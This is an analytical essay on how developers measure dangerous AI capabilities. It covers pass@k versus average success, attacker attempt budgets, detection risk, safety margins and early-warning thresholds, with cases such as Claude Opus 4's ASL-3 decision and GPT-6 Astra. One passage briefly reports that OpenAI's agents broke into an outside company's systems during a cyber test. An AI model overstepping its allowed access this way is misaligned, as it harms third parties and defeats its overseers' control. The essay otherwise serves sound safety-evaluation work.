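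An average over many tasks also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so "succeeds half the time" describes most of those tasks poorly. If one of the tasks it always completed were dangerous, the model would already be fully reliable at it, whatever the average.

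OpenAI's estimates of its agents' work vary in the same way, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Evaluators judging a threshold about a single dangerous act need the success rate for that act. If the threshold covers a whole job, they need an average over a mix of tasks that resembles the job.

Getting the mix right is difficult. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from general capability scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap that large suggests typical performance on neat, automatically graded tasks may be a poor guide to typical performance at work.

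This view is hardest to defend when a failed attempt has few consequences. A 30% success rate would be hopeless in a junior researcher whose mistakes went unnoticed, but it may be enough for an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt has worked and try again. Such an attacker could take over a company's network on the fourth attempt with a model that usually fails.

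## The view that the attacker's number of attempts should decide

On this view, testers should report pass@k with k set to the number of attempts a real attacker would get. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs of The Last Ones suggest a success rate of about 30%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 30% chance of taking over the network with one attempt and a 97% chance with ten independent attempts. The model could therefore be over the threshold for an attacker who gets ten attempts but not for one who gets a single attempt.

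Under the "at least one" rule, the testing budget determines k. This view instead bases k on a description of the attack, so k stays the same whether the developer can afford ten test runs or a thousand. But the developer has to specify who the attacker is, what an attempt costs them and what happens when an attempt fails.

### What limits an attacker's attempts

Cost is the easiest limit to estimate. A run of The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a run of that length would cost between $800 and $4,000. Ten runs would cost at most $40,000, which an organized criminal group could pay.

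A fixed k goes out of date as attempts get cheaper, so it is safer to start from the attacker's budget. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. On hard tasks, where p is small, an attacker with a budget B succeeds at least once with a probability of about

1 − e^(−B ÷ (c/p))

A budget equal to the average cost of a success gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and a budget three times as large gives a 95% chance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside tester Irregular estimated Astra's cost per success at roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. An attacker with a budget that gave a 63% chance with Sol would therefore have about a 95% chance with Astra. This assumes that the estimate, which covers several sets of challenges, holds for the attacker's target.

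Extra attempts help only if the attacker can recognize a success. Suppose the attacker checks each result and acts on the first one that passes. The check accepts a correct result with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. With no limit on attempts, the result they act on is correct with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the check never accepts a wrong result, every accepted result is correct, and pass@k is the right measure. If the check is no better than guessing, it accepts correct results as often as wrong ones (s equals f), and the chance that an accepted result is correct is just the model's success rate, p, however many attempts the attacker makes. Most real checks fall in between. With a check that accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted result is correct 79% of the time if the model's success rate is 30%, but only 16% of the time if it is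 2%. Intruders know when they have taken over a network, so f, the rate at which wrong results are accepted, is close to zero in that case. It is much higher for advice about an experiment that nobody has run.

An attempt is also harder to define than the formulas suggest. When OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, the model could use up to 64 subagents, helper agents that work on parts of the job in parallel, so a single run can contain dozens of failed attempts. Anthropic found a smaller effect on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and awards up to 16 flags for the stages it reaches. Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in an uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. A developer that credits an attacker with ten attempts has to specify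 how long each one lasts and whether anyone prompts the model to continue when it stops early.

### When a failure can end the attack

Pass@k assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing except the attempt. But a failed intrusion can alert the defenders, and a failed experiment can use up scarce material. Suppose each failure ends the whole campaign with probability d. The attacker gets a second attempt only if the first one fails and the campaign survives, which happens with probability

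r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

They get a third attempt with probability r², and so on. Each attempt that takes place succeeds with probability p, so the chance of success within k attempts is

p + pr + pr² + … + pr^(k−1) = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

This is the formula for pass@k when d = 0, and it equals p when d = 1, because the attacker never gets a second attempt. The first three columns of figures below are for a model with a success rate of 30%. The last column shows the success rate a model would need for a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

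| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit | Rate needed for an even chance in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 97% | 100% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 80% | 81% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 63% | 63% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 46% | 46% | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Once d reaches 0.25, attempts after the first few add little to the attacker's chance of success. At d = 0.5, an attacker with ten attempts does no better than one with two risk-free attempts, who would have a 51% chance. For such an attack, the value of d matters more than whether k is 10 or 30.

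With no limit on attempts, the formula becomes p / (p + d(1 − p)), which equals 50% when d = p / (1 − p), or about 0.43 for a success rate of 30%. If a developer set the threshold at an even chance of taking over a network, Mythos Preview would cross it for a persistent attacker unless failures ended the campaign at least 43% of the time. The newer version, with 6 successes in 10, would cross it on the first attempt. But both success rates come from a range with no active defenders. Real defenders would sometimes stop an attack that was about to succeed, which would lower p as well as raise d.

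Estimating d is the weak point of this model. Tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection by security controls and monitoring, give indirect evidence. OpenAI reports that in one of Irregular's sets of challenges, Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks, but 52% on evasion. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3, an earlier model, gives averages of 51% on evasion and 29% on each of the other two kinds, though on a different set of challenges. If these figures hold on real networks, the risk of detection now limits an attacker with Astra more than lack of skill at breaking in.

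Developers can raise d themselves. OpenAI, for example, may restrict or ban an account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits together or to search for flaws on a large scale. But a developer shouldn't count such measures when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the decision is meant to determine whether the model needs them. Bans also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the model and was running it on their own machines. The developer should therefore base d on the target's defenses and the attacker's supplies.

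### Different attackers get different numbers

Many attacks have a stage that the attacker can practice in private. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code and working copies of the browser, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked, but only against a version that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. If an attacker had done this work, no defender would have seen it.

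The two stages of such an attack need different values of k. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of attempts, and the attacker can make 30 attempts on a private copy. The chance of getting at least one working exploit is 96%. If the attacker then gets only one try against the real target, and the exploit works half the time, the overall chance of success is 48%. Applying k = 30 to the whole attack would put that chance at 79%, and applying k = 1 would put it at 5%.

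An attacker's skill also matters. In its Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, but cautioned that a high pass@N on its network challenges may not help novices, who need the model to do everything by itself. It added that the model's ability to explore a network and test its own hypotheses could still help experts considerably. An expert can see why a run failed, fix the step that went wrong and restart from there, so later attempts are better than the first. Pass@k assumes fresh and identical attempts, so it understates what an expert could do. A novice might not know which of the 30 transcripts was the most promising.

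The total number of attempts also depends on how many attackers there are. If a model has a 2% success rate and any failure ends the campaign, a single attacker has a 2% chance of success. If 100 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. For harm to society as a whole, k has to include attempts by everyone who might try, and strong defenses at each target give less protection than the figure for a single attacker suggests.

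### How many attempts developers credit

Published figures vary widely, even within one developer's report on one model. The Claude Opus 4 card and the two cards from September 2026 describe their own methods. The figures for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, which compared developers' testing.

| Developer and model | Test | Attempts credited |
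|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Cyber challenges | pass@30 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Cyber challenges | pass@12 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | AI self-improvement | often pass@1 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Multiple-choice biology | consensus@32 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | ExploitBench | average per attempt, flags over three attempts, and total full exploits |
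| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Firefox exploits | share of 250 attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | ExploitBench | pooled over five attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | pass@1 and pass@4 |

Consensus@32 means that the model answers each question 32 times and testers grade its most common answer. This suits an attacker who can't check answers but can ask the same question many times. Its results can differ greatly from those of pass@k. If a question has two possible answers and the model answers it 31 times to avoid ties, a model that is right on 70% of attempts will have a correct majority about 99% of the time. A model that is right on 30% of attempts will have one about 1% of the time. Both would score nearly 100% on pass@31.

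Anthropic doesn't explain in the Claude Opus 4 card why it chose 30 attempts for its cyber tests. It uses the same number for web applications, where it considers a failed attempt to do the attacker little harm, and for software on remote servers, where it expects real systems to resist repeated attempts. If the number of attempts were matched to the threat, it would differ between the two.

The late-2026 cards put more weight on single attempts, partly because models now succeed so often. Even with 30 attempts at each challenge, Claude Opus 4 solved only 22 of 39 from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a pass@1 of 100% on 35 challenges from the same set. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on a test of exploiting known crashes in the Firefox browser. When a model succeeds this often, the number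 of attempts allowed can't change a verdict based on its results.

The number of attempts still matters on harder tests, and it can make two developers' scores look comparable when they aren't. OpenAI gives a model full marks for an ExploitBench flaw if any of five attempts can run code of the attacker's choosing. If none can, it counts every flag that appeared in at least one of the five, so a model can get credit for a combination it never achieved in a single attempt. Astra scored 100% under this method. Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 flags per attempt, or 74%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. The two developers also ran the test with different software, and OpenAI warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws.

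OpenAI comes closest to this section's view in its tests of safeguards. It uses automated attackers that try to get a model to give harmful help over several turns, changing their approach in response to the model. The model passes only if it resists all n attempts, and OpenAI reports how the result changes as n increases. Reporting a capability test in the same way would let readers find the result for the number of attempts they expect from the attacker that worries them.

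### The creative biology test

Anthropic explained why it preferred the mean to the best of 30 answers on its creative biology questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the questions, and Anthropic treats them as a weak proxy for the ability to help develop new biological weapons. The test had no pass mark and no human baseline yet, though SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. Anthropic planned to treat a score similar to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that the ability had not grown much.

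| Model | Mean score | Best of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.41 ± 0.10 | not published |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.81 |

Anthropic's argument that an attacker could not tell which answers were right assumes that s equals f. But an attacker doesn't have to pick an answer at random.

One option is for the attacker to use the most common answer. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a best-of-30 score of 0.81 means that Claude Opus 4 never found the right answer to 19% of the questions in 30 tries. On the other 81%, it was right 56% of the time on average (its average score of 0.45 divided by 0.81). If its success rate was close to 56% on each of those questions, the right answer would usually be the most common one, especially if the wrong answers differed from each other, and a consensus score could approach 0.81. But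 the model would get the same two scores if it always answered 44% of the questions correctly and got most of the rest right once in 30 tries. Consensus would then add nothing. Anthropic found that answers to the same question varied a lot, which fits the first case better, but only a consensus score could show which case is true.

An attacker with a laboratory could also test some of the answers. The right k is then the number of experiments they can run, which is probably more than 1 and fewer than 30. An expert might also reject some wrong answers on sight. This matters because the test is a proxy for developing new weapons, which few non-experts would attempt.

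Some evidence also supports Anthropic's view. If experts would score only about 10% on these questions, many of them would struggle to recognize a right answer. In a later exercise, teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios and submitted reports for grading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. So asking the model to choose its own best answer may not help much either. This kind of exercise has a clear advantage over a question set. Because the participants decide which of the model's ideas to use, it measures how well they recognize a good answer, which Anthropic had to assume in the creative biology test.

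The mean is therefore best treated as a low estimate of what an attacker could get from Claude Opus 4, and the best of 30 as a high estimate. A developer needs the high estimate to rule out a capability. Anthropic avoided this problem by not using the test as strong evidence for ruling out any capability.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Once a developer has chosen k, it has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The standard estimate, as in the earlier example with five runs chosen from ten, is the share of sets of k runs that contain at least one success. With n runs and c successes, there are C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) sets in all, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

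1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The obvious alternative is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the two methods give:

| k | Standard estimate | Observed rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The alternative gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if a model's true success rate is 30%, its true pass@2 is 0.51. With two runs, the standard estimate is 1 if either run succeeds and 0 otherwise. At least one run succeeds 51% of the time, so this estimate is right on average. The alternative gives 0.75 after one success, which happens 42% of the time, and 1 after two successes, which happens 9% of the time, so it averages about 0.41.

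The standard estimate is right on average but not necessarily precise. With 3 successes in 10 runs, it is exactly 1 for any k of 8 or more, because only seven runs failed and any eight must include a success. Eight new attempts could still all fail. The method also can't be used when k is larger than n, so a developer that wants to assume an attacker makes 30 attempts needs at least 30 runs, and preferably many more.

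If Anthropic made exactly 30 attempts per challenge, its pass@30 scores for Claude Opus 4 would count a challenge as solved whether the model solved it once or 15 times. For an attacker with ten attempts, the estimated chance of success would be 0.33 on the first challenge and over 0.999 on the second. If developers published the number of attempts and successes for every task, readers could calculate the estimate for any smaller number of attempts.

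### Why an average success rate is not enough

The counts have to be published task by task, because an average over a set of tasks doesn't determine the set's pass@k. Here are three ways for a model to average 30%:

| Success rates behind a 30% average | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 50% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

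The first and last rows show the extremes of pass@10. Ten attempts can't do worse than one on any task, so pass@10 can't fall below the single-attempt rate of 30%. Each extra point of success rate on a task adds less to pass@10 than the one before, so uneven rates always give a lower pass@10 than equal rates with the same average.

SRE-Bench shows how large the effect can be. Its tasks require a model to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have solved 96% and left about 10 programs unsolved, rather than about 82. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which left two unsolved. The three extra attempts solved 29% of the tasks Sol had failed at first and 93% of those Astra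 had failed. Most of Sol's failures were on tasks it could not do, while Astra's were mostly bad luck, which a persistent attacker can overcome by trying again.

Averages from Irregular's long attack scenarios hide a similar split. The average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. Sol solved 6 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and Astra solved 9. Leaving out the scenarios that each model never solved, the averages are about 45% for Sol and 66% for Astra. An attacker would do better than the overall average suggests against a target like the scenarios the model had solved, but might fail every time against a target like the others, however often they tried.

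Real targets differ in the same way as test tasks, so it matters whether an attacker can switch between them. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of companies and never into the rest. Someone who wants to get into one particular company has a 30% chance, even with ten attempts. A ransomware gang that will take any victim can try ten companies once each and has a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

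## The view that developers should act before the line is reached

Some developers strengthen safeguards before they have decided whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On this view, a mixed result near the threshold is a reason to act, because the model may already be over it or may cross it before anyone tests it again. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs of The Last Ones could be enough to justify stronger safeguards, even if the model's long-run success rate later proved too low to count as crossing.

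A developer that follows this approach needs a safety margin between the score at which it acts and the score at which it thinks danger begins. The margin has to allow for luck in a small number of runs, ability that the test failed to draw out, and progress before the next test.

### What the margin has to cover

Anthropic's two long virology tasks have a wide margin, since scores from 50% to 80% neither rule the threshold out nor rule it in. Chance can still put a model's score on either side of that range. If a model's true success rate is 65%, the middle of the range, a test of five pass/fail runs would give a score below 50% about 24% of the time and above 80% about 12% of the time. With 20 runs, those figures fall to about 5% and 4%.

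Repeating a test won't reveal ability that the test fails to draw out. GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of bugs to 71% when other researchers gave it better scaffolding. Testers also can't always tell which version of a model to use. Anthropic tested versions of its Claude 4 models that had no safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do, but the safety-trained versions scored higher on one of the virology tasks.

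The size of this allowance depends on how hard others will try to draw out the model's abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other groups may put in much more effort than Google does when it assesses risk, so Google's tests have to be conservative. The framework makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does.

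The margin needed to allow for progress between tests depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer waits before testing again. If scores rise steadily, testing twice as often halves this margin.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on evidence that put both close to its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models over this threshold. It had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and released it under the weaker ASL-2.

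The virology scores don't fully explain the difference. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two tasks, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Both of Sonnet 4's scores are in the middle zone, so neither rules out that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark, but Opus 4 was also below that mark on the second task.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's work. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 2.53 times for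 Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8 times, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still found the result "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the model having crossed the threshold.

| Test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
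|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, best of 5 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2, pass@5 | same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Uplift trial | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more significant | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |

The two models fall on different sides of the published mark on only one of these five results, the first virology task. The rest of the case for treating them differently came from how far each score was from its mark and from expert judgement. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned both models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon. They rated Sonnet 4 about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

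Anthropic followed its rules as written. They call for more evaluation, not ASL-3, when a score falls in the middle zone, and Sonnet 4 got more evaluation. But Anthropic treated an Opus 4 score on the safe side of the rule-out mark as too close, while accepting two Sonnet 4 scores on the wrong side. A developer that acted whenever a rule-out test failed to rule out the threshold would have put both models under ASL-3.

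A margin for progress would justify treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently based on their uplift trial results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times under the same grading, so Opus 4 had gained 1.0 in one generation. Subtracting that gain from the 2.8 mark gives a working mark of 1.8. Opus 4 is well above this lower mark, and Sonnet 4 is just below it.

This margin doesn't account for chance variation in the results, however. The control group's average is uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. If its true average were 15%, Sonnet 4's uplift would be 2.8 times and Opus 4's would be 4.2 times. The Sonnet 4 group had also used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned further testing but didn't expect it to change the verdict. Repeating the trial with the final version would have been the obvious way to settle the matter before release.

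The number of attempts counted also affects how worrying Sonnet 4's virology scores are. If every part of the second task were equally hard, Sonnet 4's pass@5 of 0.635 would mean a success rate of about 18% per run, and Opus 4's 0.72 about 22%. With one attempt instead of five, both models might have fallen below the 50% mark on that task. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed pass marks.

### GPT-6 Astra

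OpenAI's decision on Astra shows the approach working as intended, with a provisional finding followed by a firm one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and was still benchmarking the model. It paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

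OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated because it had already seen some of the flaws. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

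On another internal test, which asks a model to break into software similar to some of OpenAI's own, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. OpenAI also counted Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system as evidence. The experts who ran those tests supervised for safety but weren't allowed to give Astra ideas. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

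Some of the evidence suggested that Astra had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. The outside tester Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a strict reader could argue that one browser and one operating system are not many. If OpenAI had waited for indisputable evidence, it might still have been waiting when Astra was ready for release. Instead, it acted on the provisional finding, so Astra was under the stricter controls for the 25 days before the firm finding.

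It is hard to tell how much the early decision about the threshold delayed Astra, because a separate incident also caused delays. OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cyber test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

A margin changes the verdict only when a score is reasonably close to the line. Astra's biology score was far below it. OpenAI had once set a provisional mark for the Critical level at beating a widely available DNA design program in 90% of comparisons, and Astra did so in 11%.

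### Early-warning lines in current policies

Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the European Union all provide for action before a model reaches the final threshold, but they differ on what that action must be.

Google's version deals most directly with progress between tests. When it introduced the scheme, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical capability level. The current framework, from April 2026, adds "alert thresholds", which Google sets so that a model will reach one before it could reach a critical level between full assessments. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a record of Google's model documentation, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as having reached the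 alert threshold for cyber capability.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses red lines to mark intolerable outcomes and yellow lines to mark concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Of the 18 models the laboratory tested, none crossed a red line in any area and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. For the February 2026 edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 newer models and updated five of the seven risk areas, but not biology and chemistry. They tested again partly because models had improved so quickly.

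The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to leave a margin when they assess general-purpose AI. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. The allowance for safeguards concerns the risk that remains once they are in place, so it matters for the decision to release a model but not for whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

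| Scheme | What triggers early action | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's virology tasks (2025) | a score between 50% and 80% | evaluates further |
| Google's alert thresholds (2026) | a sign that the model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines (2025) | a model in the yellow zone | strengthens safeguards and controls deployment |
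| EU code of practice (2025) | a risk that is unacceptable once the margin is included, or foreseeably soon will be | restricts or withholds the model as necessary, adds safeguards and reassesses |

The Shanghai scheme and the EU code come closest to the view that a result near the line is enough to act on. Google's response plan will usually include stronger safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may instead plan to update the alert threshold.

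None of the three sets the size of the margin. The EU code requires an "appropriate" margin and leaves the size to the developer, who must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

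### Why warnings tend to come late

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model and simulations to study how quickly testers notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold. The model places every capability on a single scale of danger and gives each part of the scale a sensitivity, which is how well the available tests detect danger at that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The model assumes no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

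The chance of missing the crossing altogether is

e^(−A)

where A is the total sensitivity of the tests from the threshold up to the most dangerous level on the scale. Tests below the threshold don't count towards A, because they can't detect a crossing.

In the basic example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances one level per time step. A weak set of tests, equally sensitive at every level, detects the crossing 1.5 steps late on average and misses it just under 10% of the time. A set four times as sensitive is only half a step late. They then suppose there are few tests for levels above 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the strong set and 40% for the weak one. If the threshold is also among these poorly tested levels, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

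This supports acting at a lower threshold. In the example with few tests above level 6, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would cut the weak set's chance of missing the crossing from about 40% to 25%, by the same formula. The example also gives a reason not to put all the effort into easy tests. A developer with many tests just below the threshold and few above it may get an early warning but then be unable to tell when the model has gone further.

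Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the percentages don't describe any real testing program. Their model also has no false alarms, so it can measure the benefits of an earlier line but not the drawbacks.

### When early action is worth the cost

A developer can make two mistakes. It can strengthen safeguards for a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, which is a false alarm, or it can fail to strengthen them for a model that has, which is a miss. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of waiting is q × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

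q > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when q is above 10%. If a miss is three times as bad, it should act when q is above 25%.

For example, suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and the developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate. Suppose also that before testing, the developer considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After 3 successes and 7 failures, the weight on each rate p is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷, which gives a probability of about 11% that the model's success rate is above 50%. So the developer should act if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is three times as bad.

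The answer depends heavily on where the threshold is:

| Success rate that counts as crossing | Probability of crossing after 3 of 10 | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 0.2 times a false alarm |
| 30% | 57% | 0.8 times |
| 40% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 11% | 7.8 times |
| 60% | 3% | 33 times |

These probabilities allow only for luck in the ten runs. A developer can add the other two parts of the margin by estimating how much each would multiply the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose an attacker with better tools could double the odds. A model that scores 33% in the developer's test would then succeed 50% of the time for that attacker, so the developer needs the probability that the measured rate is above 33%, which is 47%.

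The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, so its observed odds of success were 3.5 times those of the earlier version. If a developer expected a similar gain before its next test, a measured rate of only 12.5% would be enough for the next model to reach 50% when the attacker used it.

| What the margin allows for | Measured rate that counts as crossing 50% | Probability after 3 of 10 |
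|---|---|---|
| Luck in the runs | 50% | 11% |
| Luck, and an attacker who doubles the odds | 33% | 47% |
| Luck, the attacker, and progress like that of the next version | 12.5% | 96% |

The doubling is an assumption, and the figure for progress comes from two small samples. But the allowance for better tools isn't extreme, since new scaffolding multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds by more than 40. For this result, the debate over sampling error matters less than what the developer believes about elicitation and progress. With all three allowances, the developer should act even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

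A company can estimate much of what a false alarm would cost in engineering time, lost sales and delayed work. The harm from a missed crossing is harder to estimate because it depends on attacks that might never happen. Most of that harm would also fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will require too much evidence before it acts.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms also harm people outside the company. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, the early limits on its cyber abilities would have needlessly kept companies from using it to find their own security flaws. A false alarm in cybersecurity can therefore allow attacks that better-equipped defenders would have prevented.

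A developer can reduce this cost by making its first response cheaper. Suppose a miss costs three times as much as a full false alarm, so that an 11% probability of crossing doesn't justify full safeguards. A partial response that costs a fifth as much and prevents two thirds of the harm has a bar of

0.2 / (0.2 + 2/3 × 3) = 9%

so it would be worthwhile. OpenAI's first step with Astra was of this kind, because it stopped only the internal work that didn't meet the new controls and let the rest continue.

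### When every new model is over the mark

If a miss is catastrophic, the cost rule can require a margin so wide that developers would have to act on almost every model. When a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of crossing is above 0.1%. If the developer allows only for luck, a model could bring the probability below 0.1% by failing nine runs in a row. If the developer also allows for a better-equipped attacker and for progress, the model would have to fail 51 in a row. A capable new model is unlikely to do that on any task worth using as a test.

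Some early-warning marks no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic set the threshold for its virology test, which combines text and images, at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that mark, so the results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 added little to the decision about either model. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

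A warning mark that every model exceeds may still be right, since every model may need the safeguards. But it no longer helps a developer distinguish between models, and people stop taking the warning seriously. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, even designing new tests to do so.

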